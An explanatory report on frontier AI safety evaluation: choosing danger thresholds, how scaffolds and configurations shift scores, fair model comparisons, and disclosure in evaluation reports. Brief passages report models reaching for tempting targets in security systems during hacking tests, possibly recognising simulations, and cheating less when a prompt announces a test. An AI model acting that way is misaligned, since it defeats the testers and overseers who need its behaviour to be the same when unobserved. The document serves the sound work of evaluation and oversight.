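Those protections can delay training and require substantial compute. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer, partly because of a separate security incident. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. The safeguards can also slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their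 own vulnerabilities.

The lost defensive work complicates the simple rule, because it means a false alarm can make people less safe. If it raises the harm from a false alarm from 1 to 4, the company should act at about 17% instead of 5%. Frequent false alarms might also lead staff to take the next one less seriously.

The evaluator should test the configurations that attackers in the threat model could build, not every possible configuration. If only a state intelligence agency could build a certain configuration, and the threshold concerns lone amateurs, a success in that configuration shouldn't trigger the protections meant for amateurs. OpenAI's framework and the EU code both allow for this.

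The company can also choose protections in stages. For simplicity, the table below assumes that each measure would prevent all of the harm from a miss, which is still set at 20.

| Measure | Cost if the model hasn't crossed | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring for a few weeks | 0.2 | 1% |
| Restricted access and stronger filters | 1 | 5% |
| A long halt to development | 10 | 33% |

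A small chance of danger can therefore justify monitoring without justifying a halt. OpenAI partly followed this pattern with Astra. In August it paused only the work that didn't meet its new security requirements, and kept gathering evidence. Astra turned out to be Critical, but one confirmed alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms are false.

The company bears most of the harm from a false alarm, while the public would bear most of the harm from a miss. If the company would bear only 2 of the 20 units of harm from a miss, its own interest is to act at 33%, though 5% is right for everyone together. This is a good argument for letting someone outside the company set, or at least check, the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight was largely absent from the frameworks they graded, and that most companies kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing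 development.

### Thresholds depend on their configuration

A danger threshold of 50% on a hacking test means little unless the configuration is specified. Suppose experts study a reference model that scores 50% with a budget of 2 million tokens. They decide that anything stronger would be dangerous, so they set the threshold at 50%. A year later, the evaluator raises the budget to 20 million tokens, and the same model scores 65%, above the threshold.

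If attackers could always pay for 20 million tokens, and the experts took that into account, then only the test has changed. The reference model is no more dangerous than before, so the threshold for the new test should be about 65%. If it stayed at 50%, weaker models that the experts considered safe would cross it.

But tokens may have become cheaper, so that attackers who could afford only 2 million can now afford 20 million. The reference model would then be more dangerous than before, and a somewhat weaker model could do what worried the experts, so raising the threshold to 65% would be a mistake. The evaluator should keep the threshold near 50% until the experts have reassessed what attackers can do with the models.

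An evaluator who changes the configuration should therefore test at least one old model under both the old and new configurations to measure how much the score changes. The evaluator also needs to know whether attackers' resources have changed before deciding what to do with the threshold. A company that checks neither and keeps the old threshold could accidentally make its policy stricter or looser.

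The companies' written thresholds already include parts of a configuration. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity specifies a model with tools and no human help, so a success that depended on a skilled person's guidance wouldn't meet it. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research concerns models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", meaning within a factor of five. If the human staff cost $100 million a year, a system that did their work could cost up to $500 million a year and still cross the threshold. A test of this threshold would be incomplete without a record of spending.

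Evaluators also need to choose a configuration for the comparison group. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Suppose a novice completes 10% of a laboratory task with 2021 tools, 30% with today's ordinary chatbots and 35% with a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over today's chatbots. The 25-point gain is the one to compare with OpenAI's threshold, though the 5-point gain is more useful for estimating how much risk the release adds.

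Without a fixed baseline, a series of small steps could raise novices' success rate from 10% to 80% while no single model seemed to add much. But measured against a fixed baseline, every competent model will eventually cross the threshold, including models that add no risk because stronger ones are already public. Both companies' policies allow them to consider what other developers have released, but separately from whether the model has crossed the threshold.

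### Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company needs to know whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. This requires a post-mitigation test of the real product in which people try to defeat those safeguards.

OpenAI's framework requires a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each one, and the risk that remains. Against malicious users, a company can argue that they can't get the model to help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each argument needs different evidence. A red team that tries jailbreaks for a week can show whether refusals hold. To test the monitoring, someone has to start an attack and see whether the company stops it before it does serious damage. The argument from trust depends on how well the company vets its customers, which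 no test of the model can show.

A product may also have several deployed configurations. Astra refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and Daybreak Blue customers get more access than others. A good result for the ordinary configuration doesn't apply to Daybreak Blue, where the argument for safety depends more on vetting and monitoring. The evaluator should check each configuration the company relies on, and give extra attention to whatever lets a person move from one to another, such as a stolen account.

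OpenAI also tests for harm that a model might cause without a malicious user. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark's environment, and Astra never did. The cyber safeguards weren't blocking anything during these tests, which is the right choice for measuring the model's own tendencies because a filter could hide a bad one. But the 56% doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed in the real product, where monitors might step in. Astra's result is encouraging, but the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation.

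For the most dangerous models, the company can't wait until release to make this decision. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, and by then its own staff may be using a version with fewer restrictions than any customer gets. Anthropic recommends that any developer of models able to automate research account for less restricted internal tools and for employees with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive. Testing the public product provides no evidence about these internal versions, so the company has to test them separately, treating its staff and the model itself as possible attackers.

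## Which configuration gives a fair comparison between models?

Testing against a danger threshold compares one model with a fixed level. People also compare models with each other, for instance to choose a supplier, decide which model needs closer watching, or find out whether a new release is safer than the last one. The difference between two scores can come from the models, their configurations, or chance.

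Researchers have studied this problem mostly for the scaffold, or harness. An evaluator can choose scaffolds for a comparison by one of three rules.

| Rule | Question it answers | How it can be unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scaffold: every model runs in the same one | Which model does better in this scaffold? | The scaffold may suit one model, or do so much of the work that it hides differences |
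| Own-best scaffold: each model runs in the best one known for it | Which model does better once people have built a good scaffold for it? | One developer may have put far more work into its scaffold |
| Equal effort: the evaluator spends the same time and money on each model | Which model would the same team get more out of? | Effort is hard to measure, and one model may start with a year of public advice on how to use it |

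### Two models, two winners

Suppose model A scores 60% in a shared scaffold and 62% in its own, while model B scores 50% and 70%. A leads by 10 points in the shared scaffold, but B leads by 8 when each model uses its own. A company that has built its product around the shared scaffold should prefer A. An evaluator assessing which model could do more damage should worry more about B, because an attacker can choose the scaffold.

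Under the equal-effort rule, which model scores higher may depend on how much effort the evaluator spends. Suppose neither model's own scaffold is public, so an engineer has to build one for each. After a day's work on each, A scores 61% and B 57%. After a week on each, A scores 62% and B 66%. The token budget can change the ranking in a similar way. "Equal effort" therefore means little unless the evaluator reports how much effort was spent.

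A comparison that mixes the rules answers none of these questions. A's developer could compare A's 62% with B's 50% and claim a lead of 12 points, while B's developer could compare B's 70% with A's 60% and claim a lead of 10. The same mistake is possible with real scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, on which the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 45.9%, but reached 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Comparing the 55.4% with a rival's score in the standard scaffold would credit the model with a gain that came from the scaffold.

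### What can go wrong under each rule

A shared scaffold can favor some models over others, because its developers probably tested it on particular models. Model developers also train their models inside particular scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another.

A shared scaffold can also do too much of the task itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable database. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model in it scored 96.8. The scoring was also flawed because it checked the format of the records but not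 their content. When the models had to do the work themselves and the scorer checked the records against the right answers, eight models' average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

Under the own-best rule, a low score may only show that nobody has connected the scaffold properly. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% on a coding benchmark when minimally connected to it and 73.4% when fully connected. A small developer's model could look weak for this reason, and an attacker with good engineers could fix the connection. The own-best score is therefore a fair guide to what customers can get today, but a less reliable one to what the model could do later.

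Under the equal-effort rule, the evaluator has to decide what to equalise. Equal spending buys more runs of a cheap model than of an expensive one, and the cost also depends on the scaffold. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in the most expensive of three scaffolds as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. Equal hours are easier to arrange, but a popular model has published prompts and scaffolds that a new one lacks. I don't think the evaluator should try to correct for that advantage when the threat model concerns ordinary criminals, since they can use the same published material.

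### Splitting the variation

An evaluator who runs several models in several scaffolds, more than once each, can estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the average score of model m in scaffold h on run σ as

ȳ(m, h, σ) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, σ).

μ is the average score over all models and scaffolds. The model effect α(m) is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and the scaffold effect β(h) is the same for the scaffold. The interaction γ(m, h) is what remains of the pair's average after subtracting those three terms, so it is positive when a scaffold suits a model unusually well. ε is the difference between one run's score and the average for that pair.

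If every model has run in every scaffold the same number of times, squaring each term and summing over all runs gives four amounts that add up to the total variation. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient records. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and chance between runs for 18%.

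We can see what the terms do by supposing that the same scaffold, X, suits both model A and model B best.

| | Shared scaffold | Scaffold X | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Scaffold's average | 55 | 66 | 60.5 |

The model effects are only +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The scaffold effects are −5.5 for the shared scaffold and +5.5 for X. Without an interaction, A would score 55.5 in the shared scaffold and 66.5 in X, and B would score one point less in each. The interaction is the 4.5-point difference between these scores and the actual score in every cell.

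A's lead over B in any scaffold is

α(A) − α(B) + γ(A, h) − γ(B, h).

The scaffold effect β(h) cancels because it is the same for both models. In the shared scaffold, A's lead is 1 + 9 = 10 points, and in X it is 1 − 9 = −8. A scaffold that lifted every model by the same amount would leave A one point ahead. The ranking can change only through the interaction, or by chance if the evaluator runs each pair too few times.

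A study can truthfully report that scaffolds have very large effects on scores even if they never change which model scores highest. Those effects still matter for a danger threshold, which depends on the absolute score. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), all four models scored lower in Aider, a code-editing scaffold, than in the more general OpenCode. GLM-4.6 scored 0.34 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who used Aider for every model would treat them alike but underestimate all of them.

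### Evidence that the scaffold decides

Some of the largest reported scaffold effects come from a public leaderboard that ran the same models in a scaffold built for software engineering and in a general one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that moving to the general scaffold cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22 points.

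Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks. The "minimal" scaffold had no way to recover from errors. The "improved" scaffold compressed the agent's history and retried failed steps. The "full" scaffold also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
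|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. Switching scaffolds reversed the order of the models in six of the nine combinations of a model pair and a scaffold pair.

When I split these nine averages as Wang and colleagues do, I get about 88% for the scaffold, 9% for the interaction and 3% for the model. So most of the 7.8 comes from better scaffolds raising all three models' scores. The order changed because Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that were almost level to begin with. Three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

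*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, where 1 means full agreement. The analysis covers about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The estimates range from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, which tests whether agents can use websites, to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether they can reproduce scientific results. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The 95% interval for the lowest estimate runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

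Hardy and colleagues also show why adding tasks may not help. The reliability of a ranking of models is

V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/t + V(MS)/s + V(E)/(ts)],

where t is the number of tasks, s is the number of scaffolds, and V(M) is the variance of the lasting differences between models. V(MT) and V(MS) are the interactions of models with tasks and with scaffolds, and V(E) is everything left over. More tasks shrink every unwanted term except V(MS)/s, which only more scaffolds can reduce. By their estimate, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web it would have gone from 0.148 to 0.153.

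On the same leaderboards, the rankings of complete systems (each a model with its scaffold) were very reliable, at 0.935 or above. A customer can therefore trust these rankings when choosing between finished products, though a researcher can learn little from them about the underlying models.

Other studies found large gaps without always testing whether the order of models changed:

- Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the choice of scaffold moved one Claude Opus model by up to 28 points on a test of general assistance. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, and the results did not bear this out.
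- In *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office work, each of ten models ran in ten setups. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was between 6.7 and 17.2 points.

### Evidence that the model decides

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task. They tested each model with a common scaffold and with its developer's own scaffold. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the models' effects spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.2 times the 0.087 spanned by the scaffolds' effects.

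*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a set of hard professional tasks, also found that pass rates varied more between models than between scaffolds. With GPT-5.5 fixed, the pass rate ranged from 19.1% in the worst of five scaffolds to 24.0% in the best, a span of 4.9 points. With the scaffold fixed, twelve models spanned 16.8 points, about 3.4 times as much. The larger number of models explains only part of that gap, since twelve draws from a bell curve would span about 1.4 times as much as five on average.

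Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same test. They ran seven models on real software problems in three widely used scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent). On the 45 hardest tasks, an identical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Averaged over the models, no scaffold was detectably better than another.

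Even so, they found some strong interactions between model and scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because Claude Code asked the model to continue when its reply hit the length limit and OpenCode didn't. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

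### How both can be right

The choice of models explains much of the conflict. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were nearly tied, while Shi and colleagues included models ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Even if scaffolds behaved identically in both studies, they would seem to matter more relative to the model in the first, because its models differ less in performance.

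The choice of scaffolds works the same way. Claude Code and OpenCode are both mature products that let an agent edit files, run commands and keep working, so switching between them makes less difference than switching from a specialised scaffold to a general one, or from a minimal one to a full one.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the scaffold and its interaction with the model explained 40% of the variation on finding facts in long patient histories, compared with about a quarter overall. Scaffolds also often differed in whether the agent submitted an answer at all. The share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54, while scores on the questions that every scaffold answered mostly differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately measures how often a run ends normally with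 something to grade. In its 52,168 runs, the scaffold with the most completed runs for a model did not always have the best task scores.

The statistics differ too. The ratio of 5.2 from Shi and colleagues compares one average effect per model with one per scaffold. If a scaffold raised one model's score by 10 points and lowered another's by 10, its average effect would be zero. The study also ran each developer's scaffold only with that developer's models, so it can't show how Claude, for example, would have done in OpenAI's scaffold. A large ratio is good evidence that a much stronger model will win in almost any reasonable scaffold, but it provides little evidence about which of two closely matched models will win.

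### Chance between runs

Some of the apparent conflict is probably noise. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another, and its score varied by up to 0.267 across scaffolds. When they reran one of the twelve model-scaffold combinations unchanged, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That is only two more tasks out of 15, but it is half the largest scaffold effect in the study.

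Liu and Han's numbers give a rough estimate of how much a score varies between runs. If a rerun flips 13% of 45 tasks, about six tasks change. If each is equally likely to change in either direction, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 tasks (more than 5 percentage points). Two runs of the same model could therefore easily differ by 5 points, and a report with one run of each model might present a gap that size as a lead.

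A difference between scaffolds can be statistically significant in one run but not in another. In the first of two runs on the larger task set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a significant difference. Over both runs, no difference was significant. Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun beside every difference between scaffolds. This also seems sensible for differences between models, especially small ones.

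### Should everyone use one locked scaffold?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison. In a *locked-harness* test, every model runs in the same specified scaffold. In a *factorial* test, the evaluator varies both the models and the scaffolds and reports how much each contributes. The smallest factorial test has two models and two scaffolds. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) applies a similar rule to a larger grid, comparing models only within the same scaffold and scaffolds only with the same model.

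A locked scaffold requires fewer runs, is easy to repeat and makes it hard for a developer to gain an advantage by picking a flattering setup. But its ranking holds only for that scaffold, and the scaffold goes out of date. The factorial test shows whether the ranking stays the same when the scaffold changes, but it at least doubles the number of runs. Under Hardy and colleagues' formula, an evaluator on a fixed budget could add a second scaffold by using fewer tasks, as long as enough tasks remain to keep the noise down.

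*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, once per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in six scaffolds and came second in the other. Kimi-K3 came ninth in Claude Code but joint third in OpenCode. Testing in a single locked scaffold would probably have identified the leader correctly but could have badly misranked Kimi-K3, which suggests that the extra expense of using several scaffolds is more worthwhile when the full ranking matters.

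Yao and colleagues also tested giving each model its own scaffold. For each model, they chose the best of the seven scaffolds on one set of tasks and measured the result on others. Compared with the best approach that used a single scaffold for all models, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.53 to 2.73 points. The average score, which gives partial credit, rose or fell by no more than 0.14 points.

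This is close to an equal-effort comparison, because every model was tried with the same seven scaffolds. The small gains suggest that using one good scaffold for all models often lowers their scores only slightly on average. All seven scaffolds already existed, so the results don't show how much a week of engineering for one model could add. The share of completed tasks may also be the better measure for dangerous work, because an attack that is 80% finished often achieves nothing.

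### Does this apply to dangerous capabilities?

Most of this evidence comes from coding, office work and web browsing. It probably applies best to hacking, which also involves long runs, software tools and results that the agent can check. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) offers some direct evidence. With the same model, the best single scaffold solved 15 of 33 hacking challenges, while four scaffolds together solved 17, or 19 when they could share what they found. However, several runs of a single scaffold would probably also solve more challenges in total than one run. Because the study used only one model, it also can't show whether the scaffold changes which model is better at hacking.

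The 54 benchmarks used by Shi and colleagues include CyberGym, which tests reproducing software flaws, and StrongReject, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. The ratio of 5.2 pools all 54, so the ratio for either of these two could be quite different.

I would be more cautious about applying these results to evaluations for chemical and biological weapons. Many such evaluations are sets of questions or measure how much a model helps a person in a laboratory. A scaffold does less when a model answers a single question, and in a laboratory the person does much of what a scaffold does for a software agent, such as noticing mistakes and deciding what to try next. In laboratory tests, the equivalent of using the same scaffold would then be using participants with the same skills and training.

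On dangerous tasks, a capable model can also score below a weaker one because it refuses. If one developer supplies a helpful-only version and the other doesn't, the comparison is unfair even if the scaffold is identical. The evaluator needs to either remove the safeguards from both models or state that the test compares products.

Tests of safety behaviour also show small average effects with large exceptions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points, but the third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

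Individual models' scores changed much more. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the question-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, shifting the gap between them by 35.6 points. This happened partly because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so the models were answering a different kind of question. Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, not help with weapons, but the result is a good reason to use more than one scaffold when checking any claim that one model is safer than another.

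### Is the new model safer than its predecessor?

Developers often publish a new model's results beside those of the previous one. By then the filters, the system prompt and the scaffold may have changed along with the weights. To find out what the new weights contributed, the evaluator has to run both models in both configurations. Here are invented rates of compliance with harmful requests:

| | Old configuration | New configuration |
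|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 9% |
| New model | 18% | 8% |

The old product complied with 20% of requests and the new one complies with 8%, so the developer can truthfully say its new product is safer. But the new model's compliance rate is only 2 points lower than the old model's in the old configuration, and 1 point lower in the new one. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the configuration, and customers who access the model without the new filters won't get that part. The developer could also have made the old model much safer by updating its filters.

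If the new model complied with 25% of requests in the old configuration, it would be less safe than its predecessor in that configuration, but the published comparison would still show compliance falling from 20% to 8%. Running both models only in the new configuration would miss this, but running them only in the old one could be unfair to the new model, which may need a larger token budget or a different prompt format.

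Liu and Han's results include a real example for capability, which compares DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the 45 hard coding tasks. Where there are two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Tasks solved out of 45 | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |

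The new model solved eight more tasks in OpenCode, a gain of almost 18 percentage points. It gained one or two tasks in Claude Code and lost one or two in mini-SWE-agent, but a rerun might change either result by that much. A developer could report progress, stagnation or decline from these same results, depending on which configuration it chose.

Updating the scaffold doesn't always matter. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, the number of tasks it solved changed by at most one. But evaluators can't know in advance whether an update will matter, and a safety result may be more sensitive to the configuration than a coding score. In peralice's experiment on cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated 23 points less often than Fable 5.1 by default, but 46 points less often with one line in the prompt announcing a test.

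The evaluator can rerun the old model only if someone kept it, along with the old scaffold, prompts and filters. The evaluator should use the same tasks, environment and judge for all four sets of results. If the old model is no longer available, the developer can still compare the two products as tested, but can't tell how much of the difference comes from the new model.

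## What must a report disclose about its configuration?

The configuration details needed to rerun an evaluation also let readers check whether the result supports the claim a developer bases on it.

Suppose a developer writes, "Our model solved 12% of our hacking tasks, so it poses little cyber risk." To check this, a reader has to know which model the developer tested, whether anything limited its performance, what tools and resources it had, how hard the developer looked for a better configuration, and which attackers the claim covers. The table lists what a report must disclose to answer these questions.

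| Item | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | Customers can't tell whether the result applies to the model they use |
| System prompt | A model that misbehaved on its own looks the same as one that followed an order |
| Reasoning effort and sampling settings | Someone reruns the test at lower effort, gets a lower score and thinks the first one was wrong |
| Tools, including internet access | A failure may only mean that the agent had no debugger, and a success may mean that it found the answers online |
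| Scaffold | The model gets credit for work that the scaffold did |
| Token budget | An agent that ran out of tokens looks the same as one that was stuck |
| Attempts, and how the evaluator combined them | A rare success looks like a reliable skill, or the reverse |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal looks like an inability |
| Fine-tuning | Readers can't tell whether an ordinary customer could get the same result |
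| Search effort | Nobody can judge how much a failure proves |
| Configurations tried and rejected | A lucky winner looks like a good one, and gaps in the search stay hidden |
| The claim that the result should support | Readers supply a claim of their own, often a broader one |

A report can omit even the model's name. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) points out that the UK AI Safety Institute published results for five language models without naming them. Readers learned something about the models of the time, but people who used one of the five couldn't act on the results.

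A report should disclose the scaffold because a test of an agent evaluates "the harness and the model working together", as Anthropic writes in a guide for engineers.

The number of attempts is of little use without the rule for combining their results. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each of 11 independent attempts. Its average success rate is 10%, its chance of at least one success is about 69%, and its chance of succeeding on most attempts is about 0.03%. An evaluator could truthfully report any of these numbers as the result of 11 attempts.

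Evaluators have little incentive to publish the configurations they rejected, since these are mostly failures. But readers can use the list to see how many configurations the reported one was chosen from, and so how much of its score may be luck. They can also see what the evaluator didn't try. If a report lists 30 prompts and a single scaffold, a reader who suspects that the scaffold was the problem knows to test others.

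A report should describe the configuration that actually ran, which may differ from the one the evaluator planned. The partner that told Claude it had no internet access would have made the same mistake in its report, in good faith. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. A careful report would also explain how the evaluator checked the settings, for example by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test.

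Alongside the configuration, a report should state the claim it is meant to support, because readers can't judge whether the configuration was suitable without it. In Batalis's example, a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed, even if the two skills overlap. A summary label can hide a similar gap between results and claim. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an article on how companies document safety, examines the persuasion tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, where one "medium risk" label covers mixed findings for different modalities. The article recommends that reports disclose the rule that turned the results into the label, the state of the safeguards and the remaining uncertainty.

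### What the published guidance asks for

NAAIMES goes into the most detail about settings. In its July 2026 guide, it tells evaluators to report reasoning effort alongside results and to document the sampling settings, the host, how many trials they ran and how they combined them. Evaluators should state whether safeguards were on and justify the choice. If they tried jailbreaks, they should describe the methods and effects. NAAIMES also asks them to keep full logs, with the model version and the exact version of the test code.

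Under the guide, evaluators should "maintain clear records" of the configurations they tried and rejected, and of why they chose the final settings. The guide doesn't explicitly require them to publish these records, though the records are meant to help other people judge whether the test was fair. If the records stay inside the company, an auditor can use them but an ordinary reader can't.

A report should also state how many tasks the final score is based on, because following the guide can leave few tasks for the final test. The guide suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. An evaluator with 100 tasks might then base the published score on 25. If the model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of that score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few tasks may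 want to keep more of them for the final test.

The guide covers automated tests of capability but leaves out agents, safeguard testing, propensity and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't fully cover a test like Zero Energy. For agents it refers readers to other work, including AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards institute. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026. The draft covers agents as well as language models, and one of its three parts deals with analysing and reporting results. Both the guide and the draft are voluntary.

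In November, Anthropic published recommendations for tests of propensity, one of the subjects that NAAIMES leaves out. One of their points applies to the whole list: when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Anthropic says a safety test checks whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input", so a reader needs to see the input or a close description of it. The exact prompt probably matters more in a propensity test than in a capability test, because the prompt may itself be a request for the bad behaviour. Search effort usually matters less.

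Tests of how much a model helps a person need further entries, such as the participants' skills and the tools available to the comparison group. The US institute has begun to cover these tests too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft for comment on 24 November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.)

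These documents mostly cover different kinds of test, so they complement one another more than they conflict. A developer that tests a model's capabilities, its propensities and how much it helps novices has to draw on several of them.

### What companies disclose

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the provisions of the EU's code of practice.

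| Developer and model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits and scaffolding in cyber tests; tools, five attempts, revised prompts and helpful-only versions in tests on weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tools and 12 attempts in cyber tests; several attempts in tests of AI research; helpful-only versions, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools and 10–50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 retries in tests for deceptive behaviour |
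| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok-4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

The last row means that readers had no way to find out whether those five developers did any elicitation, which makes a low danger score for any of these models hard to interpret.

OpenAI named the right methods, but its system card didn't specify which tests used helpful-only versions, scaffolding or special prompts. A reader who saw a low score couldn't tell whether OpenAI had used all of these methods on that test or none of them. A report must list the methods used for each result, or at least for each group of results that share a configuration.

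Reporting the total running time isn't enough either. For its machine-learning tests, Google reported 43 runs of 45 minutes in one case and 16 runs of two hours in another. Both add up to about 32 hours, but an agent that needs 90 minutes to solve a problem could succeed only in the two-hour runs.

Company documents from 2026 are clearer about safeguards, at least in places. Anthropic stated which Claude Opus 5.5 results came from versions with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-6 Astra. These examples include little about search effort or rejected configurations, which readers need most when a company argues that a model can't do something.

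A complete list of settings also wouldn't explain why a score is reassuring, and critics of the companies' 2025 reports complained mainly that this explanation was missing. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently help with the key stages of building a weapon of mass destruction, and supported this with six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but didn't give Opus 4's results on them. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed on two of the three, yet Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous cyber ability in Opus 4.

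In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR's review (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

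### Reasons for withholding details

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A third reason for withholding test questions is that developers may train models on published ones, deliberately or by accident. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason but publishes its results and methods.

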